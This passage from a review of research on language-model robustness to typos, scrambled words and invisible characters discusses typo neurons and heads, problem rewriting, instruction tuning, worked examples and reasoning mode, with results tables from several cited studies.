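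| | 7 | 92% | 92% | 80% | 86% |
| | 14 | 95% | 94% | 82% | 92% |
| | 32 | 96% | 96% | 85% | 93% |

Switching off the typo neurons lowered accuracy more than switching off random ones in all ten models, which is causal evidence that the models use these neurons to answer misspelled questions. But the models need them for clean questions too. In seven of the ten, accuracy fell by at least as many points on clean questions as on misspelled ones. Gemma 2 2B, for example, lost 16 points on clean definitions and 13 on misspelled ones. Tsuji and colleagues conclude that these neurons probably also handle grammar or word structure in general. The best evidence for neurons with a special role in typos comes from three of the Qwen models (3, 14 and 32 billion parameters), which lost 4 or 5 points more on misspelled definitions than on clean ones.

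Larger models usually depended less on their typo neurons. Turning these neurons off lowered scores on misspelled definitions by 13 points for the smallest Gemma and 4 for the largest, and by 21 points for the smallest Qwen and 11 for the largest. This may be because a larger model has more neurons that can perform the same function. Small differences are unreliable because each experiment ran only once. Gemma 2 9B, for example, scored 3 points higher with random neurons off than with all neurons on.

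The design also favours larger models in two ways. Each model had its own set of 5,000 best words, and a large model may have been more certain of its set than a small one, so its certainty could drop further before it made a mistake. The researchers also chose the important words by examining the smallest model with the same tokenizer, and those words may matter less to the larger models. Gan and colleagues' test has the same bias.

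The position of the typo neurons is harder to interpret. All the models had many in the middle layers, Gemma 2 also had many in the early layers, and Llama and Qwen had many in the late layers. Earlier research had suggested that early layers combine tokens into words and middle layers take in the wider context, so Tsuji and colleagues infer that models use both nearby letters and the rest of the sentence to fix a typo. They base this on which neurons were active, and they acknowledge that their score cannot separate neurons that repair a typo from neurons that the typo has disturbed. In Gemma 2 2B, typo neurons halfway through the model were more active when the model got the word wrong.

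### Attention heads

Tsuji and colleagues applied a similar test to attention heads. They measured how evenly each head spread its attention over the earlier tokens and called the 1.5% of heads whose spread changed most "typo heads". Most of these spread their attention more widely when there was a typo, which the researchers take as a sign that they use more of the context.

Switching off typo heads gave no evidence that they play a special role in larger models. With one typo in the definition, Gemma 2 27B's accuracy fell from 95% to 67% without its typo heads, but to 33% without the same number of random heads. Gemma 2 2B showed the opposite pattern, scoring 75% without its typo heads and 80% without random ones. The researchers conclude that typo heads matter more in small models, but they drew only one random set for each model. In Llama and the two larger Qwen models, removing either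 set left accuracy at 17% or less, so the models were too damaged to compare the two sets.

### Rewriting the problem before solving it

A model can also repair a text by writing out a clean version in its answer before solving the problem. Zhuo and colleagues sorted the answers of Qwen3-30B-A3B (with reasoning mode off) and Llama 3.1 70B by whether they contained a correct rewrite, a rewrite with errors or no rewrite. The table gives the share of answers of each type, with their accuracy in brackets.

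| Model | Damage | Correct rewrite | Rewrite with errors | No rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | One invisible character after each visible one | 22.4% (93%) | 44.9% (28%) | 32.7% (33%) |
| | Typos in 30% of words | 67.3% (70%) | 30.1% (4%) | 2.6% (0%) |
| | Typos in all words | 16.2% (3%) | 45.6% (1%) | 38.2% (0%) |
| | 30% of words scrambled | 86.0% (81%) | 13.6% (11%) | 0.4% (0%) |
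| | All words scrambled | 47.7% (63%) | 52.0% (17%) | 0.3% (0%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | One invisible character after each visible one | 0.2% (100%) | 4.8% (17%) | 95.1% (10%) |

Qwen tried to rewrite nearly every problem with scrambled words or moderate typos. It did so less often with invisible characters, and Llama hardly ever did. Llama is the larger model, so rewriting does not simply become more common with size. Zhuo and colleagues did not count rewrites for the other sizes of Qwen.

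Qwen's tendency to rewrite the problem may come partly from the test. The researchers gave Qwen instructions in Chinese and Llama instructions in English, while the maths problems were in English. A model working in Chinese may copy out the English problem before translating it, which would count as a rewrite even if the copying had nothing to do with repairing errors.

Answers with a correct rewrite of the problem were right far more often, but this is only a correlation, because a problem that is easy to read is easier both to rewrite and to solve. The "correct" labels may also be wrong, since Qwen3-30B-A3B itself labelled the rewrites. With typos in every word, only 3% of the answers with a rewrite labelled correct reached the right result, although the model solved 94% of the clean problems. Many of those rewrites probably contained mistakes that the labelling missed.

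Asking a model to rewrite the text is a better test because the researchers control the request. When the text had one invisible character after each visible one, telling Qwen to remove the meaningless characters raised its accuracy from 43.4% to 66.0%, and a solved example that included a rewrite raised it to 78.8%. Llama's accuracy rose from 10.0% to 16.2% with the instruction and to 50.8% with the example. Llama could therefore do much of the repair but seldom tried unless prompted. The instruction also revealed that the text contained invisible characters, so that information may account for part of the gains.

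For scrambled words and typos, Zhuo and colleagues compared a request to rewrite with a request not to.

| Damage | No request | Told to rewrite | Told not to rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos in 30% of words | 48.2% | 48.7% | 47.6% |
| Typos in 50% of words | 29.5% | 25.3% | 28.1% |
| 30% of words scrambled | 71.6% | 76.0% | 68.8% |
| 50% of words scrambled | 60.5% | 64.6% | 56.6% |
| 70% of words scrambled | 51.3% | 51.8% | 43.1% |
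| All words scrambled | 40.7% | 34.5% | 35.0% |

Rewriting helped when some of the words were scrambled. Qwen scored 7 to 9 points higher when told to rewrite the problem than when told not to. It got much of that gain without any instruction, because it usually rewrote the problem anyway. With typos in 30% of the words, the gap was 1.1 points, or about 15 questions. Zhuo and colleagues count this as an improvement, but it could be chance. With typos in half the words, Qwen was least accurate when told to rewrite.

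Qwen wrote its clean versions in whole words, even when the solved example spelled out every letter as a separate token. Zhuo and colleagues therefore think the model recovers each word internally and that writing out the problem mainly helps it grasp the overall meaning. They suggest two internal mechanisms but tested neither by intervention. For scrambled words, they suggest that the model's position encoding gives neighbouring letters similar values, which may let the model treat them as a group. For invisible characters, they show that some attention heads in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen attend mainly to the visible letters. But they recorded this with three invisible characters after each visible one, a condition in which that model solved only 0.3% of the problems, so finding the visible letters was not enough for it to read the text.

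## Does instruction tuning or reasoning training change the trend?

Instruction tuning raises a model's scores, but there is no good evidence that it shrinks the share of accuracy lost to typos. Some researchers conclude that it makes models more fragile, but this depends on measuring the loss in points rather than as a share of the original score. Reasoning mode has a clearer effect. In the largest test that compares the same models with and without it, reasoning mode recovered 6 to 18 points on maths problems with typos in 30% of the words, although it made GPT-5.4 do worse in a smaller test.

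### Why tuning could help or hurt

Instruction tuning trains a model on requests paired with good answers. If real users wrote those requests, some contain typos, and the model is trained to answer them as though the spelling were correct. *Broken Tokens?* found that further-trained versions of a model handled words split into single characters much better, which fits this explanation.

Instruction tuning on clean requests could make models less tolerant of typos. Developers often use requests that people have edited or another model has written, and these contain few misspellings. A model might then learn to connect a task only with its clean wording. Zhao and colleagues suspect this happens and think current tuning leaves models underprepared for noisy input.

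Instruction tuning and reasoning training may each have a small effect on the trend. Models probably learn to handle misspellings mostly during base training, because tuning uses far less text.

### Nine base models and their tuned versions

The MulTypo tests included base and tuned versions of nine models, three sizes from each of three families. The tuned models scored higher overall, but with typos in 10% or 40% of the words, they often lost at least as many points as the base models. The tuned Gemma models, for example, averaged about 48 on clean maths problems and about 33 with typos in 40% of the words, a loss of 15 points, or 31%.

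Zhao and colleagues published the base models' scores only as a bar chart, so their relative losses cannot be calculated exactly. Suppose the base Gemma models averaged 30 on the clean problems. If they also lost 15 points, they would lose half their score. To lose a smaller share than the tuned models, they would have to lose fewer than 9.4 points. Tuned models could therefore be more brittle in both points and share of score only where they lost many more points than the base models, and the published numbers aren't enough to identify any such cases.

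The paper's wording varies. Its abstract suggests that tuning "may increase brittleness under noise", while its results section calls the two kinds of model "equally brittle" and concludes that tuning does not improve robustness. The evidence best supports this last conclusion, and only when robustness is measured in points lost.

The comparison also can't show whether the effect of tuning depends on size, because each bar averages the three sizes in a family.

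The test format may have put the tuned models at a disadvantage. The prompts end in cues such as "Answer:" or "Label:", which suit a model trained to continue text. Tuned models also tend to give longer explanations, so if typos lengthened the answers, the 200-token limit in maths would have cut theirs off more often than the base models'.

A second comparison gives mixed results. *LANTERN* (Kodavali and Singh, 2026) tested twelve open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, including base and tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. It put typos, doubled letters or missing letters into 10%, 30% or 50% of the words in multiple-choice questions and left the answer options clean. On MMLU, accuracy fell steadily as the noise increased, and the tuned Llama 3.1 8B was among the models that lost most. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the test, both versions of Gemma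 2 2B did slightly better with typos than without. On MuSR, which asks multi-step questions about short stories, the tuned Mistral also gained slightly.

Gains like these more likely reflect chance or low scores on clean text than a real benefit from typos. Kodavali and Singh generated the noise with three random seeds, and the MMLU scores had a standard deviation of 0.5 to 1.0. They found no clear link between size and robustness. Microsoft's Phi models had the steepest losses. Phi-3.5-mini lost 10.6% on MMLU, and Phi-4, the largest model in the study, lost 9.8% on MuSR. Kodavali and Singh suggest that the Phi models' training data contained little noisy text because it was largely synthetic and filtered. If so, training on clean text does make models more fragile, but the harm can start well before instruction tuning.

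Their paper also concludes that tuned models are more robust than base models. That conclusion comes from a separate experiment with no typos, in which they changed the request itself, for example by asking for four different answers instead of two. Tuning teaches models to follow requests, so a tuned model should do better on this test whether or not it can read misspelled words.

Two tuned models of the same size can also differ widely in how well they tolerate typos. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tests 41 open models on sorting requests to a voice assistant by purpose. Typos lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by 1.3 points and that of the older Qwen2-7B-Instruct by about 11 points. Without typos, Qwen2 had the highest accuracy of all the models, at 71.8%. Other competitive models lost between 6.9 and 26 points. The test used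 500 requests and a single random set of typos, so Qwen2.5's loss could easily be a few points larger in another run. Size still can't easily explain the gap, because both models have 7 billion parameters. The two generations also have different base models, so the difference may not come from their tuning.

### The claim that tuning worsens robustness

*Token Constraint Decoding Improves Robustness on Question Answering for Large Language Models* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) states that instruction tuning "may worsen robustness" to requests reworded with obscure synonyms or complicated paraphrases. This claim doesn't concern typos, and the paper's experiments don't test it. It appears in the review of earlier work without a citation of its own.

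Yao and colleagues studied irregular spacing, such as an extra space after the cue "Answer:". On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-choice questions, this lowered the accuracy of the tuned Gemma 3 1B from 43% to zero. Guessing would have scored about 20%, so a failure to understand the questions can't fully explain the drop. When they penalised every token that was not an allowed answer and told the model which answers it could give, accuracy rose to more than 40%. The spacing probably had little effect on which answers the model chose, but made it write them in a form that the scoring rejected. A typo test that accepts only exact answers could exaggerate the losses of tuned models in the same way.

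### Typos in the instruction itself

Zhao and colleagues never put typos in the instruction that tells the model what to do. This keeps the task clear, but people who make typos when writing to a chatbot make them in the instruction too. A typo there could do more harm than one elsewhere, because the model might do the wrong task. It could also do less, because instructions usually contain common words and the rest of the message often shows what the person wants.

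Before MulTypo, *Resilience of Large Language Models for Noisy Instructions* (Wang et al., 2024) examined errors from speech recognition and scanned text. According to *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025), these errors lowered performance significantly, and Wang and colleagues also tried having language models correct the instructions first. The 2025 paper instead tests whether training a model on noisy instructions helps it adapt to altered ones.

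Correcting the instruction first seems to help in at least some tasks. *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions* (2025) found that, on classification tasks, having a model correct the instruction over several passes prevented a considerable part of the performance loss. This worked far better than combining the results from several versions of the instruction or training the model to give altered and original instructions similar internal representations. Base models corrected instructions as well as models fine-tuned for it, so fine-tuning is not essential.

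### Worked examples

Adding solved examples to a prompt can raise scores without making a model more tolerant of typos. Zhao and colleagues gave their tuned models zero, one, three or five examples. Gemma and Qwen improved with up to three examples, but the gap between their clean and noisy scores hardly changed. OLMo did not improve and sometimes did worse, perhaps because its training text was mostly English and examples in other languages interfered with its answers.

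The questions in these examples also contained typos and were answered properly, but the gap still didn't narrow. Because the scores rose while the gap in points stayed the same, the relative loss must have shrunk a little.

Examples may help more when the noise is in the instruction than when it is in the question. *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* describes a 2023 study in which an instruction-tuned model handled altered instructions fairly well with examples but poorly without them. This makes sense because examples can show the task when the instruction is garbled, but they can't supply a fact missing from the question.

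The content of the examples also matters. When the text contained invisible characters, a solved example that first rewrote the problem cleanly nearly doubled Qwen3-30B-A3B's accuracy. The MulTypo examples showed only questions and answers, without a step for repairing the text.

### Reasoning mode on damaged maths problems

A model in reasoning mode writes a long series of intermediate steps before its answer, and developers train it to do this by rewarding correct final answers. The best evidence on how this mode affects accuracy under noise comes from *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*, in which Zhuo and colleagues ran three models on the same 1,319 GSM8K problems with reasoning off and on. DeepSeek offers its V3.1 model as DeepSeek-Chat with reasoning off and as DeepSeek-Reasoner with it on. Each cell in the table gives accuracy with reasoning off,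 then on.

| Condition | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen3-235B-A22B | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.1% → 95.6% | 94.8% → 96.4% | 96.3% → 94.4% |
| Typos, 30% of words | 48.2% → 61.6% | 50.3% → 68.4% | 69.0% → 74.8% |
| Typos, 50% of words | 29.5% → 37.6% | 38.7% → 51.0% | 52.8% → 61.4% |
| Typos, 70% of words | 12.2% → 18.5% | 20.0% → 29.9% | 35.9% → 45.7% |
| Typos, all words | 1.1% → 2.7% | 3.3% → 6.6% | 11.9% → 16.0% |
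| Scrambled, 30% of words | 71.6% → 81.5% | 85.7% → 91.8% | 87.5% → 91.9% |
| Scrambled, 70% of words | 51.3% → 61.2% | 76.0% → 88.2% | 84.2% → 91.1% |
| Scrambled, all words | 40.7% → 38.4% | 71.6% → 58.0% | 82.6% → 90.4% |

(The clean score of the larger Qwen with reasoning on is 95.6% in one of the paper's tables and 96.4% in two others.)

Reasoning raised accuracy in every test with typos. With 30% of the words damaged, the smaller Qwen's accuracy rose by 13.4 points, or about 177 more problems solved. The share of its clean accuracy that it lost to typos fell from 49% to 36%, while the larger Qwen's fell from 47% to about 29% and DeepSeek's from 28% to 21%. The smaller Qwen's ratio of errors with typos to errors on clean problems barely improved, from 8.8 to 8.7, because reasoning also removed about a quarter of its few errors on clean problems.

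Reasoning also increased the advantage of size under typos. With typos in 30% of the words, the larger Qwen led the smaller one by 2.1 points with reasoning off and by 6.8 with it on. At the next two noise rates, reasoning raised the lead from 9.2 to 13.4 points and from 7.8 to 11.4. The comparison covers only two sizes in one family, and both are mixture-of-experts models, so it is weak evidence of how much a small ordinary model would gain from reasoning.

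The exception is text with every word scrambled, where reasoning lowered the larger Qwen's accuracy by 13.6 points. The smaller Qwen lost 2.3 points, which could be chance, while DeepSeek gained 7.8. The larger Qwen's drop looks odd because the same model with reasoning on solved 88.2% of the problems when 70% of the words were scrambled. A limit on answer length might explain the drop, though Zhuo and colleagues did not test this. They used the default limit of the developer's service for this model, and the model may run out of room before it answers if it works through a fully scrambled problem letter by letter.

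### Repairing the text or solving the problem better?

Reasoning changed the three models' scores on clean problems by less than two points, so better arithmetic can't account for much of the gain under typos. But the clean problems were so easy for the models that their scores had almost no room to rise. Reasoning might still help a model solve a half-legible problem, for instance by letting it try several readings and keep the one that makes sense.

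In tests with one invisible character after every visible one, reasoning raised the smaller Qwen's accuracy from 43.4% to 57.5%. When Zhuo and colleagues told the model to remove the meaningless characters, it scored 66.0% with reasoning off and 72.8% with it on. The instruction reduced the advantage of reasoning from 14.1 points to 6.8, so about half of the original advantage could have come from noticing and removing the noise, which the model can also do when told to.

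Reasoning did not make the models write out corrected copies of the text more often. With one invisible character after each visible one, 21.7% of the smaller Qwen's answers contained a correct rewrite with reasoning on, against 22.4% with it off. If Zhuo and colleagues classified only the final answers, they would have missed any corrections in the reasoning.

Reasoning also lets a model check its reading against the problem's requirements, though such a check can reveal a misreading without showing the correct one. In one sample answer in the paper, the problem was about a robe that takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half as much white. The model misread "robe" as "robot" and "bolts" as "balls", and arrived at 2.5. According to the prompt, answers were always whole numbers, so the model reread the text, but it settled on 2 instead of 3.

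In a direct test, Zhu and colleagues separated the two jobs by having one model repair the text and another solve the problem. They also tested three other remedies, all on text in which 10% of the words had one typo each. The table shows how many points each remedy added to or subtracted from a model's accuracy, out of the points lost to typos. Each cell is based on 100 questions, so one point is one question.

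| Remedy | BoolQ, wrong keys | BoolQ, swaps | GSM8K, wrong keys | GSM8K, swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spell-checker | +3 of 10 | −1 of 10 | +2 of 16 | −4 of 14 |
| Prompt that warns of noise | −15 of 10 | −8 of 10 | −4 of 16 | −7 of 14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B repairs its own input | −60 of 10 | −62 of 10 | +8 of 16 | 0 of 14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B repairs the input | +8 of 7 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 21 | 0 of 20 |

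Most of the small changes could be chance, but the drop on BoolQ is too large for that. When the 8-billion-parameter Llama rewrote its own input, its accuracy with wrong-key typos fell from 73% to 13% because the rewriting altered the passage that the questions were about. Guessing would score 50% on yes/no questions, so many of the replies probably contained no answer that the scoring could read. In *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, clean-up worked on instructions, which contain few facts to lose.

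The 70-billion-parameter Llama did no such damage, but its repairs recovered none of the lost accuracy on maths. Zhu and colleagues' typos could change digits, and a changed number looks like any other number, so nothing marks it as an error for a rewriter to correct. Zhuo and colleagues damaged only words made entirely of letters, so the digits in each problem were unchanged. A model that could reason about the rest of the sentence had a good chance of recovering the damaged words.

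This difference may also partly explain why reasoning hurt GPT-5.4 in Zhu and colleagues' test. A model that starts from a wrong number will reach a wrong answer however carefully it works, which would explain why reasoning didn't help but not why it did harm. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026), a test of models that use software tools under noisy conditions, suggests a possible cause. Models with reasoning were less robust than those without in most of its scenarios, and their written steps often invented details that made the noise seem reasonable. This explanation is still a guess, because the noise there was not mainly spelling and GPT-5.4's larger loss with reasoning comes from a small test.

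Reasoning can be worth using even when typos still cause a large drop in accuracy. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step raised its accuracy on clean GSM8K problems from 42% to 90%. When the problems contained swapped letters, its accuracy with reasoning was still 28 points higher than its accuracy on clean problems without reasoning.
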